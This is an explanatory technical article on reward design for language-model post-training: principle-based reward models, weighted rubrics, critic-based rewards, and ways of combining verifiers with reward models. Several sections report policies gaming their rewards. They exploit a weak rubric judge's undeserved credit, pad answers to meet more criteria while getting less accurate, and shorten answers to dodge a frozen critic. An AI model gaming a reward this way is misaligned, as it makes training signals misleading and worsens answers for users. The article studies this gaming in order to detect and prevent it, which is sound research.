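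The table compares two reward models trained on these labels against a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same prompts and answers. The team built PrincipleBench, which has 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators agreed that only one answer met a principle such as clarity or avoiding repetition.

| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
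| Yes-or-no principles, scalar | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Yes-or-no principles, judge | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

Part of the scalar model's lead over the Bradley–Terry model comes from extra information. The team gave the scalar model a suitable principle for each category of test question, but gave the Bradley–Terry model none. When the principle was always "accuracy of information", the scalar model scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 70.9 on JudgeBench, where its lead was only two points.

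The judge, which reasons before it answers, has the best scores on the two benchmarks that mostly measure correctness, but it did worse than the scalar Bradley–Terry model on PrincipleBench. It identified the less repetitive answer in 82% of pairs, compared with 100% for the scalar model, and the more relevant one in 80%, compared with 95%. Wang and colleagues suspect that judges built on reasoning models focus heavily on correctness because those models were trained on mathematics and code. If they are right, training on checkable tasks can make a judge worse at assessing other qualities, when developers hope it will make the judge better. The evidence is only suggestive, because the judge started from Qwen3-32B and the scalar model from a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

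The judge was still useful for training a policy. Training with it raised Qwen3-32B's score on Arena Hard v2, a set of difficult requests, from 44.0 to 55.6.

### Weighted rubrics

A general principle such as clarity applies to almost any answer. A *rubric* can be far more specific, because its author writes the criteria for a single prompt and gives each one a weight. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

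r = (w_1 c_1 + … + w_k c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k),

where w_j is the weight of criterion j, and c_j is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the reference, the formula gives 1 or 0, so RLVR is the special case of a rubric with one criterion.

With more criteria, answers can earn partial credit. Even when every attempt at a hard question fails overall, GRPO can learn from the difference between an attempt that meets three criteria and one that meets none. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues found in controlled tests of instruction-following that partial credit from a checklist worked better than a single verdict on the whole answer.

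Gunjal and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o write rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, using reference answers as a guide. GPT-4o-mini then scored the answers of a 7-billion-parameter policy. The best results came when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the formula. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, the policy trained this way had a relative gain of up to 31% over a policy whose judge gave a rating without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%.

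GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the 31% gain may reflect that model's grading tendencies. The GPQA gain doesn't have this problem, but it is much smaller.

Another experiment on HealthBench separated the rubric's contribution from the reference answer's. The policies were trained on 3,500 of the benchmark's prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the judge used for its rating | HealthBench score (%) |
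|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the prompt | 23.9 |
| A reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8 |

A reference answer alone added 7.8 points and a rubric alone added 8.1, while a rubric written from a reference added 12.0. Showing the judge a good answer can therefore provide much of a rubric's benefit. Weights seemed to matter little, since removing them in another comparison raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%.

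Rubrics also made the judges more accurate. Gunjal and colleagues took answers that practitioners had approved, made a worse version of each, and asked judges of several sizes to score both. Every judge ranked the pairs more accurately with a rubric, and the smallest judges improved most. Rubrics written without a reference answer also helped, but less. The judges received no training in this experiment, so the improvement came from better instructions and does not depend on transfer.

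### Scoring a short piece of advice

Suppose a user writes that a flatmate owes them £240 for a sofa and avoids the subject. The user asks whether to bring it up, requests a message to send, and limits the reply to fewer than 80 words. The policy generates two answers.

Answer A: "Yes, ask now. Send this: 'I am writing about the £240 you owe me for the sofa. Payment is due by Friday. You may simply have forgotten.'"

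Answer B: "Yes, and it's easier to ask sooner. You could send, 'Hey, could you send me the sofa money when you get paid on Friday? If this month's tight, we can split it.'"

| Criterion | Checked by | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reply has fewer than 80 words | Program | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The message states the amount, £240 | Program | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The reply says whether to raise the subject | Judge | 3 | 1 | 1 |
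| The message proposes a time to pay | Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The message allows for an innocent explanation | Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The message contains no threats or insults | Judge | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The weights add up to 10, so A scores 10/10 = 1.0 and B scores 9/10 = 0.9. If these were the only two answers in a group, GRPO would give A an advantage of +1 and B an advantage of −1. Yet most people would probably rather send B, because A sounds like a debt collector. The rubric has no criterion for tone, and A's extra point is for including an amount the flatmate already knows.

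The developer could add a criterion, "the message sounds like one friend writing to another", with a weight of 3. A would then score 10/13 = 0.77 and B 12/13 = 0.92. This corrects the ranking, but somebody has to notice the problem first, and the new criterion is the kind of broad judgement that the rubric was meant to replace.

Splitting the judgement reduces some errors because independent mistakes on separate criteria partly cancel out, as Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*. In the original rubric, if the judge's errors on its four criteria are independent and equally large, the error in the total has a standard deviation 0.42 times that of a single criterion (√(3² + 2² + 2² + 1²) / 10). If the judge makes the same error on all four, perhaps because a confident tone raises all its scores, the ratio is 0.8. Policies learn to exploit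 such shared errors, and adding criteria does not average them out.

### A critic that looks for one error

A long biography may contain thirty facts, and a program has endless possible inputs, so checking every criterion takes a lot of work or is impossible. *RLAC* (2025) trains a critic to name one point where an answer probably fails, such as a wrong date or an input that crashes the program. If an external validator confirms the error, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

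A rubric averages scores across its criteria, so a high score on one can make up for failure on another. In RLAC, an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, so its score is the minimum over all of them. The critic is meant to find the lowest-scoring criterion without searching the whole list.

In one test, policies based on Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies, and the validator compared the named facts with Wikipedia. RLAC raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9% using 77,000 checks. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% using 439,000 checks, and training with a conventional reward model reached 72.3%. In programming, RLAC averaged 53.2% across several benchmarks, while a policy trained on all the available tests averaged 52.3%. RLAC ran about 2% as many tests.

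The validator is essential. When the experimenters replaced its verdicts with random ones, the policy ended up slightly less accurate than before training.

RLAC also compares a frozen critic with one that keeps learning, a comparison the developers of Kimi K2 did not publish. In the programming task, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, as the policy learned to avoid them. The updated critic's share stayed above 39%. With biographies, a smaller policy facing a frozen critic became more accurate mainly by writing less. It gave 19.6 correct facts per biography before training and 17.8 after, compared with 21.6 after training with an updated critic.

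These results support using checkable rewards to keep a critic up to date, but only for errors that something outside the critic can confirm. *RLAC* suggests stories as a future application. A validator could detect a change in a character's eye colour, but it would have no fact to check if the critic complained that the ending was disappointing. Developers can also add factuality checks to an ordinary reward model's score and leave that model to judge the other aspects of quality.

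### Judges that give undeserved credit

A language model usually decides whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric, and a policy can learn which of the judge's mistakes earn reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers against the same rubrics, but their scores did not affect training.

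Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so most of the newly earned credit was undeserved by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Medical policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in the same way as the smaller one.

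The damage also appeared on HealthBench. The policy with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy with the strong judge kept improving. *Rubrics as Rewards* also used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. Its policies may have mostly improved, but the choice of judge is a good reason to confirm their gains with a different one.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes about equally often: accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, giving credit for something the answer only implied, and accepting a related point in place of the required one. In the sofa example, a judge might decide that "pay me back soon" proposes a time to pay. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both.

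A better judge removed most of the problem here, but better judges have not always been enough. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes runs on HealthBench, with both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, in which the training reward rose while a panel of stronger models found that the answers met less of the rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that judges also favour answers from their own model family and that, even on objective criteria, they can pass wrong answers at rates of up to 50%.

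Developers can at least stop training before the harm grows. Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the point where the stronger models' scores peaked. The training reward, by contrast, kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

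### Answers that meet more criteria and are worse

A perfect judge would still have preferred the debt collector's message. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same problem in their medical run with the strong judge. They had the three stronger models compare answers from before and after training. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they were not.

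After training, the policy's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The likely explanation is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to things it should avoid or get right. Training raised the share of the first kind of criteria that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer about high blood pressure, but not every way of padding it or getting it subtly wrong.

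No people took part in the comparison, and the models that preferred the shorter answers may be biased toward brevity, while a worried patient might prefer the complete answer. Such a bias could explain some of the loss in conciseness, but it is unlikely to explain the loss in correctness. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that the trained policy made more incorrect claims as its answers grew longer. They ran each configuration only once and did not test whether different rubrics would have prevented the decline.

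The better argument for rubrics is that a developer can see what a rubric leaves out. Once they notice that padding doesn't lower an answer's score, they can add a criterion against it, whereas a scalar reward model's bias toward long answers is hidden in its parameters. This works for faults that people can describe. For humour or creative writing, where Spangher and colleagues found that written criteria miss part of what people prefer, a longer rubric would probably still leave out a good deal.

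### Whose criteria

The sofa rubric gives credit for allowing an innocent explanation, so a firmer message would score lower, even though a user who has already asked three times may want one. Every rubric contains choices like this, including Kimi K2's, which rewards decisive answers. When a model writes the rubrics, these choices may not be deliberate. One science rubric in *Rubrics as Rewards* gives credit for explaining how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, a word that seems to be a misspelling of "emulsifiers" copied from the question.

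People who write rubrics can reduce the problem by working out what the user wants before they write any criteria. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), rubric writers first read several answers and restate the user's intention in their own words. Without this step, a rubric for "improve my Spanish" might reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Wang and colleagues' reward model offers another remedy by letting users supply their own principles when they use it.

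People can also read a rubric and dispute it, which they cannot do with a scalar reward model. But the rubric may leave the hardest choice open. If one answer is clearer and the other more accurate, a rubric that lists both qualities without weights does not determine a winner. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that judges without reasoning settle such conflicts by inventing a rule, such as choosing the answer that wins on more criteria. The best-scoring variant of *Rubrics as Rewards* has the same weakness, since its judge decides how to combine the criteria.

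Even if people agree on criteria such as clarity, they can still disagree about whether an answer meets them. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* tested this with human ratings and no language model. Picking the winner from a rater's own scores on the criteria contradicted that rater's judgement in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons, compared with 28.8% when using the average scores of other raters.

### Making rubrics harder to exploit

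Several methods prevent extra content from making up for a serious fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Each group also has a failure clause, a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. The four criteria for the sofa message would form one group worth 6 points, and its failure clause could be that the message reads like a formal demand. Answer A's score would then fall from 1.0 to 0.4. Answer B's score would also fall to 0.4 because it leaves out the £240, so grouping can penalize a trivial omission as heavily as a serious fault.

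*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by marking each criterion as essential or additional. Failing any essential criterion reduces the whole reward to zero, while failing an additional one subtracts only that criterion's weight. If tone were essential and the amount additional, A would score 0 and B would still score well.

Yu and colleagues, whose policy answers questions about images, also use a program to check as many criteria as possible. For each of these criteria, a language model copies the relevant value, such as a time or a number, from the policy's answer, and the program compares it with the correct value. The language model never sees the correct value, so it cannot fill it in for the policy. A judge assesses the remaining criteria, about 39% of those in the reward model's training data.

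They tested the reward model on answers written to trick it. It gave undeserved credit on 18.0% of criteria with the program and 21.2% without it, while its accuracy on ordinary answers hardly changed. Policies trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 benchmarks than policies trained by RLVR on the final answer alone. The benchmarks were mostly tasks with definite answers, so the gain shows that finer checking helps on such tasks, but not how much it would help with advice.

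Other methods change the rubric itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every training step, so the policy cannot tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts. Dropping criteria cannot add a missing one, so a rubric with no criterion for tone would need RubricArmor's repair step.

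Verifiable rewards can also train the model that applies the rubric. Yu and colleagues had several leading models score sample answers on each criterion, took the median as the label, and rewarded their reward model for matching it. Before training, it handled 71.7% of criteria correctly. Imitating the leading models' outputs raised this to 94.3%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 95.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning to follow the procedure. The labels also relied on the leading models' judgement wherever a criterion called for it.

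## Combining a verifier and a reward model in one training run

A rubric combines checks and judgements in the score for a single answer, but a developer who trains one policy on both mathematics and conversation has to combine them across a whole training run. GRPO requires one number for each answer, whether it comes from the verifier, the reward model or both. How the developer combines the two affects what the policy learns but does not change the reward model.

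Developers use four main designs, often more than one in the same recipe.

| Design | How an answer gets its reward | What speaks for it |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The verifier scores checkable prompts and the reward model scores the rest | The policy can't exploit the reward model on mathematics |
| Weighted sum | Each reward is multiplied by a weight, and the results are added | Every answer can earn credit for both correctness and quality |
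| Gating | The reward model's score counts only if the answer passes the check | Polish can't make up for a wrong answer |
| Staging | The policy trains on one reward first and on another later | Each stage can have its own prompts, length limit and number of steps |

### The scale problem

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a mathematics problem. A and B are correct, but the reward model gives its highest score to C, which is wrong.

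| Answer | Verifier | Reward model | Plain sum | Verifier + reward model / 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.10 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 7 | 1.30 |
| C | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0.45 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.15 |

Adding the two rewards without scaling ranks the incorrect answer C first, and GRPO gives it an advantage of +1.35. The correct answer A gets −0.96, the same as the incorrect answer D. Dividing the reward model's scores by 20 before adding them ranks both correct answers first. The reward model's scores still determine the order of those two, with advantages of +0.75 for A and +1.18 for B.

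Any divisor above 7 would have worked here, because the scores span 7 points and a correct answer gets a bonus of 1. But a divisor that works early in training may be too small later. When Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on a reward model's scores alone in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, the average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. With a divisor of 20, a wrong answer that scores 30 gets a reward of 1.5, while a correct answer that scores 5 gets 1.25.

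GRPO's normalisation does not help, because it happens after the rewards are added and cannot change the order of the totals. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, points out that the reward with the larger variance can dominate the sum even if the other has a substantial weight. In the example, the reward model's scores have 30 times the variance of the verifier's.

When every answer in a group has the same kind of reward, as with routing, normalising within the group removes the problem of mismatched scales. The rewards for a group of mathematics answers and for a group of chat answers then both have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, whatever units they started in.

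A developer can also normalise the two rewards separately and then add them. The verifier's rewards become +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the reward model's scores become −1.10, +0.37, +1.46 and −0.73. The totals are −0.10 for A, +1.37 for B, +0.46 for C and −1.73 for D. B now ranks first, but the incorrect C still scores higher than the correct A. Separate normalisation gives the two rewards equal influence, which is too much for the reward model if correctness is supposed to take priority.

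For groups of eight answers, giving the reward model a weight below 0.5 fixes this. Two normalised scores in such a group differ by at most 4, and the verifier separates correct from incorrect answers by at least 2, so every correct answer still scores higher than every incorrect one. But if all eight answers are wrong, the verifier contributes nothing and the reward model alone determines which of them the policy learns to imitate.

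### Routing in DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* described an early recipe for using both rewards in January 2025, mainly by routing each type of prompt to one of them. In the last round of reinforcement learning, rule-based checks scored mathematics, code and logic, while reward models scored general prompts for helpfulness or safety. DeepSeek also added a small reward to every answer for reasoning in the right language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

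The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 preference pairs. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the pairs by judging each one four times with the answers in random order, and the team kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also kept the lengths of preferred and rejected answers similar overall, so that the model would not learn to reward length. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. The safety model, trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning as well.

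DeepSeek limited the preference reward in two ways. It used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, because it had found that policies exploit such models in large-scale training and that retraining them takes a lot of compute. It also introduced the general prompts and their preference rewards only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. The 400-step limit probably depends on the reward model, and a better one might allow more steps.

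### Training on one reward or both

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared routing with training on a single reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems scored by a rule-based checker, on real chat prompts scored by a scalar reward model, or on both. In the mixed run, each batch contained both kinds of prompt.

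One study used online DPO, which samples new answers throughout training and forms preference pairs from them. Each mathematics pair contained a correct answer and an incorrect one, and each chat pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. DPO uses only which answer in a pair is preferred, so the verifier's and reward model's scores don't need to be on the same scale.

| Training | MATH500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
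|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both, mixed | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

The first two benchmarks test mathematics and the other two test open-ended requests, with GPT-4o as the judge. Training only on chat lowered the policy's MATH500 score by 12 points. The mixed run kept nearly all the benefit of training on mathematics alone and matched or beat the chat-only run on open-ended requests.

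Some of the mixed run's lead on open-ended requests may come from extra data, since it used 50,000 chat prompts and the chat-only run used 1,000. The same problem affects the comparison of the two orders, because the run that ended with chat had up to 100,000 chat prompts. That run's loss in mathematics is harder to attribute to extra data. On MATH500, its second stage erased the gain from the first and left the policy 14 points below its starting score.

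The run that ended with mathematics is more surprising, because its AlpacaEval score rose from 62.8 to 71.9 during a stage with no chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest this happened because the two open-ended benchmarks include some mathematics and code. Mathematics training alone raised the original model's AlpacaEval score by only 4 points, which they don't regard as real transfer. Yin and colleagues, who also studied mixing and order, saw a much larger gain from mathematics alone, but they started from a base model.

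### Adding checks to a reward model's score

Routing works poorly for a prompt such as "Describe the causes of the First World War in under 200 words". A program can check the length and a search can check the dates, but neither can judge the explanation. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, score such answers with a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ w_i · a_i(x, y),

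where r_RM is the reward model's score, a_i is the result of check i, and λ and w_i are weights. A language model reads the prompt x and selects the checks to include in the sum.

The system checks factual accuracy and instruction following. To check accuracy, a language model finds the claims on which two answers differ, gathers evidence about those claims and scores each answer 0 or 1. This takes far fewer searches than checking every fact. To check instruction following, the language model extracts constraints such as a word limit and writes a Python program to test each one. An answer's score is the share of constraints it meets.

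The system used ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, and GPT-4o mini ran the checks. Peng and colleagues tested it on chat pairs from RM-Bench, knowledge questions from JudgeBench and a new set of 444 pairs about following instructions. It scored 72.5 on average, compared with 56.5 for ArmoRM alone and 45.9 for GPT-4o mini when it judged the pairs directly. Each check helped mainly on the kind of task it was designed for. Without the factual check, accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 73.1% to 54.0%, and without the instruction check, accuracy on the new set fell from 75.5% to 60.4%.

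In this design, adding checkable rewards to the reward model produces a combined scorer that ranks answers better than the reward model alone. ArmoRM itself is unchanged, so the improvement disappears on any prompt where neither check applies. The factual check is also less verifiable than it sounds, because by default its evidence comes from GPT-4o mini's memory. Using a web search instead lowered the average to 70.3, perhaps because the results included irrelevant pages.

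Peng and colleagues set every weight to 1, which is safe only if the reward model's scores vary about as little as the checks' scores. If the reward model's scores ranged from 2 to 9, the checks would hardly matter. They also had the system label preference pairs and trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on them with DPO. On several benchmarks, this policy beat one trained on ArmoRM's labels. DPO on fixed pairs gives a policy less opportunity to exploit the scorer than long reinforcement learning does, so this test provides little evidence about reward hacking.

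Combining a verifier's reward with a reward model's score in a weighted sum did not help when Tao and colleagues trained policies on mathematics. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, which is built for mathematics. With verifier weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the policies scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on problems with easily checked answers, compared with 58.3 for a policy trained with the verifier alone. *Tulu 3* reported a similar result for school mathematics.

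### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies another fault of summing rewards before normalizing them. Suppose a policy writes two answers, each scored by two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If one answer earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1. If the better answer earns both rewards, the advantages are the same, even though its total reward has doubled.

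GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. In a group of two answers scored by two rewards, the better answer gets +1 if it wins on one reward and ties on the other, and +2 if it wins on both. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards.

In five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy at calling software tools was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With rewards for correct mathematics and for staying under 4,000 tokens, GDPO reached 29.4% on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GRPO reached 23.1%. The model had scored 29.8% before training, so GDPO mostly avoided the loss that GRPO caused, while both made the answers much shorter. Leaving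 out the division by the standard deviation did not work, because the policy then never learned the required format.

All of these rewards came from programs, and none from a reward model of people's preferences. GDPO should help when a reward model's large spread would outweigh the verifier, but as the four answers show, it won't necessarily put correct answers first. Later work has adopted it, including *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), which trains a search agent. But *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, lists GDPO as an idea that failed.

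### Letting the verifier gate the reward model

Weights are an unreliable way to set priorities between two rewards if one is easier to earn than the other. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with one reward for correct mathematics and another for short answers. The policy first learned to be brief, partly by giving up accuracy. Cutting the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.5 barely changed how often its answers exceeded the length limit.

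Giving the length reward only to correct answers raised GDPO's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, and raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. The policy had started to write longer answers to problems that needed them. Adjusting the reward weight also had a more predictable effect than before.

A reward model can take the place of the length reward. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, needed this when they trained Nvidia's models to follow instructions such as "write a summary within 300 words". A checker that counts words gives full marks to a bad summary of 250 words, and the policy's general quality fell when the checker was the only reward. They therefore used

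r = 1 + sigmoid(z) if the answer passes the check, and r = 0 otherwise,

where z is the reward model's score after normalisation within the group. The sigmoid keeps the second term between 0 and 1. For the four answers in the example, the rewards are 1.25 for A, 1.59 for B, and 0 for C and D. C's high score no longer matters.

Gates also work on open-ended prompts if a program or a model can detect one serious fault. StepFun's *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes a policy that answers questions about text and images. When a prompt has no reference answer, a judge scores the response, but a fabricated citation or link reduces the reward to zero. The essential criteria in Yu and colleagues' rubrics work the same way. Verma recommends gating on correctness when a policy has learned to exploit a reward with several parts, and describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps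 while accuracy fell.

A gate makes the verifier's mistakes more harmful. If a strict checker rejects a correct answer because of its notation, the answer receives zero reward, however highly the reward model scores it. The gate also provides no signal when every answer in a group fails, which happens most often on the hardest problems.

### Ranking the wrong answers as well

HERO (hybrid ensemble reward optimisation), the method in Tao and colleagues' paper, keeps the verifier's division but lets the reward model rank the answers on both sides of it. Within each side, it rescales the reward model's scores to a narrow band:

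r = −α + 2α · s for answers that fail, and r = 1 − β + 2β · s for answers that pass,

where s is 0 for the lowest-scoring answer on that side and 1 for the highest. With α and β at 0.05, A gets 0.95, B gets 1.05, C gets 0.05 and D gets −0.05. No wrong answer can overtake a correct one, whatever the reward model's original scale.

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on 2,000 problems at a time. The first number in each table cell is average accuracy on four tests that a program can mark. The second is the average on two tests whose answers are hard for a program to check, so GPT-4o compared the policy's answers with the reference answers.

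| Training problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Both | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row. A second policy, built on a weaker model, also did better on average with HERO, though the gain was smaller when it trained on easily checked problems. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one made no clear difference, so how the rewards were combined seems to have mattered more than the size of the reward model.

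Ranking the wrong answers contributed more than ranking the correct ones. One reason may be that the checker had rejected some correct answers, and HERO lets the reward model score these higher than the other rejected answers. Another may be that the policy can learn from problems it never solves, by moving towards attempts that come closer.

The narrow bands give less protection than they appear to. If all four answers in the example were wrong, HERO would compress their scores into a range of 0.1, but GRPO would then undo the compression by dividing by the standard deviation. C would get an advantage of +1.46, the same as without a verifier. The reward model alone therefore determines the training signal on problems the policy always fails, where it is probably least accurate.

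The risk depends on the reward model. AceMath-7B-RM specialises in mathematics, and in a sample of groups from training it scored a correct answer above an incorrect one about 79% of the time on average, but in 13.7% of the groups it did little better than chance. A general reward model might do worse and reward a confident tone in failed proofs.

HERO also multiplies the rewards for a prompt by a larger number when the reward model's scores for it vary widely, on the theory that such prompts are more informative. This can matter only if the training code doesn't divide by the standard deviation, since that division cancels any factor shared by the whole group. Tao and colleagues report that it improved results by 1.2 points on easily checked problems and 3.8 points on one of the harder sets.

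HERO's "hard-to-verify" problems are still mathematics problems with reference answers. The experiments therefore support using the method when programs can't reliably compare an answer with the reference, but they don't show whether it would work for essays or advice.

### Training in stages

Nemotron-Cascade trains on one kind of task at a time. Checking a mathematics answer is almost instant, but running code against tests takes much longer, so a mixed batch can't finish until the code tests do. Training in separate stages avoids this delay and lets developers choose a suitable length limit for each kind of task.

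Wang and colleagues trained first with the preference reward, then on instructions, mathematics, competitive programming and software repair. The table shows how their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored through the first three stages. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, and LiveCodeBench tests programming.

| After | Arena-Hard | IFEval | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
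|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 71.7 | 66.3 | 71.6 | 56.7 |
| Preference reward | 89.9 | 45.5 | 75.1 | 67.3 |
| Instructions, with the gate | 86.3 | 83.3 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 84.0 | 84.7 | 80.2 | 68.1 |

The preference stage raised the programming score by more than 10 points, although its prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the reward model, which discouraged repetition and padding, so more of the policy's reasoning fitted within the length limit. The recipe also routes prompts by subject as well as training in stages. They removed mathematics prompts from the preference stage because including them had lowered the AIME 2025 score by 2% in an early experiment.

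The same stage lowered IFEval by 21 points. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that people like, and those answers sometimes conflicted with strict instructions. The next stage raised IFEval above its level before the drop but lowered Arena-Hard by a few points.

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting because the policy trains on its own answers and keeps old behaviors that still earn reward. They accept that forgetting can occur when two rewards conflict, as with the fall in IFEval. In a more serious example, Lanchantin and colleagues' policy lost all its progress in mathematics during a chat stage.

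The best order is not fixed. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved instruction training to the start and put the preference stage later. They found that instruction training harmed general quality, while the new preference stage hardly affected instruction following, so the preference stage could come later to repair the harm. The new stage used a large judge that reasons before scoring instead of a scalar reward model, ran for about 30 steps instead of 800, and had a KL penalty. Any of these changes could explain why it no longer harmed instruction following.

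Yang and colleagues added a distillation stage to recover skills that had declined. The policy learned from the best earlier checkpoint in each field, much as DeepSeek-V4 learned from its specialists. In 52 steps, its score on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard rose from 40.6 to 71.0. Training with the preference reward took 160 steps to reach that level from the same starting point.

StepFun put the preference reward between two stages of checkable tasks. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* describes 600 iterations with verifiable rewards, then 300 with the preference reward on prompts chosen because they had no definite answer. The policy then learned to combine several attempts at a problem into one answer, in 500 more iterations with verifiable rewards. The final model did well on both kinds of benchmark, but StepFun doesn't compare this order with any other.

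### Choosing a design

Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, code and checkable instructions, so it is more useful for protecting correctness than for improving prose. How best to combine a verifier and a reward model depends mainly on how much of an answer's quality the verifier can check.

- If each prompt either has a full check or has none, use routing and mix both kinds in each batch. Adding a reward model's score to a reliable mathematics checker has brought little benefit, and it gives the policy something to exploit.
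- If the check covers a requirement but not the quality of the answer, as with a word limit, use a gate. Test the checker on correct answers in unusual forms first, because the gate gives every wrongly rejected answer nothing.
- If the policy fails some problems on every attempt, HERO can provide a signal where a gate cannot. It needs a reward model that can judge the subject, and a developer should look at which failed answers that model prefers.
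- If several checks each give partial evidence and none should decide the matter alone, use a weighted sum. Normalise the rewards separately, then count how often a wrong answer outranks a correct one in a sample of groups. If it happens often, lower the reward model's weight.
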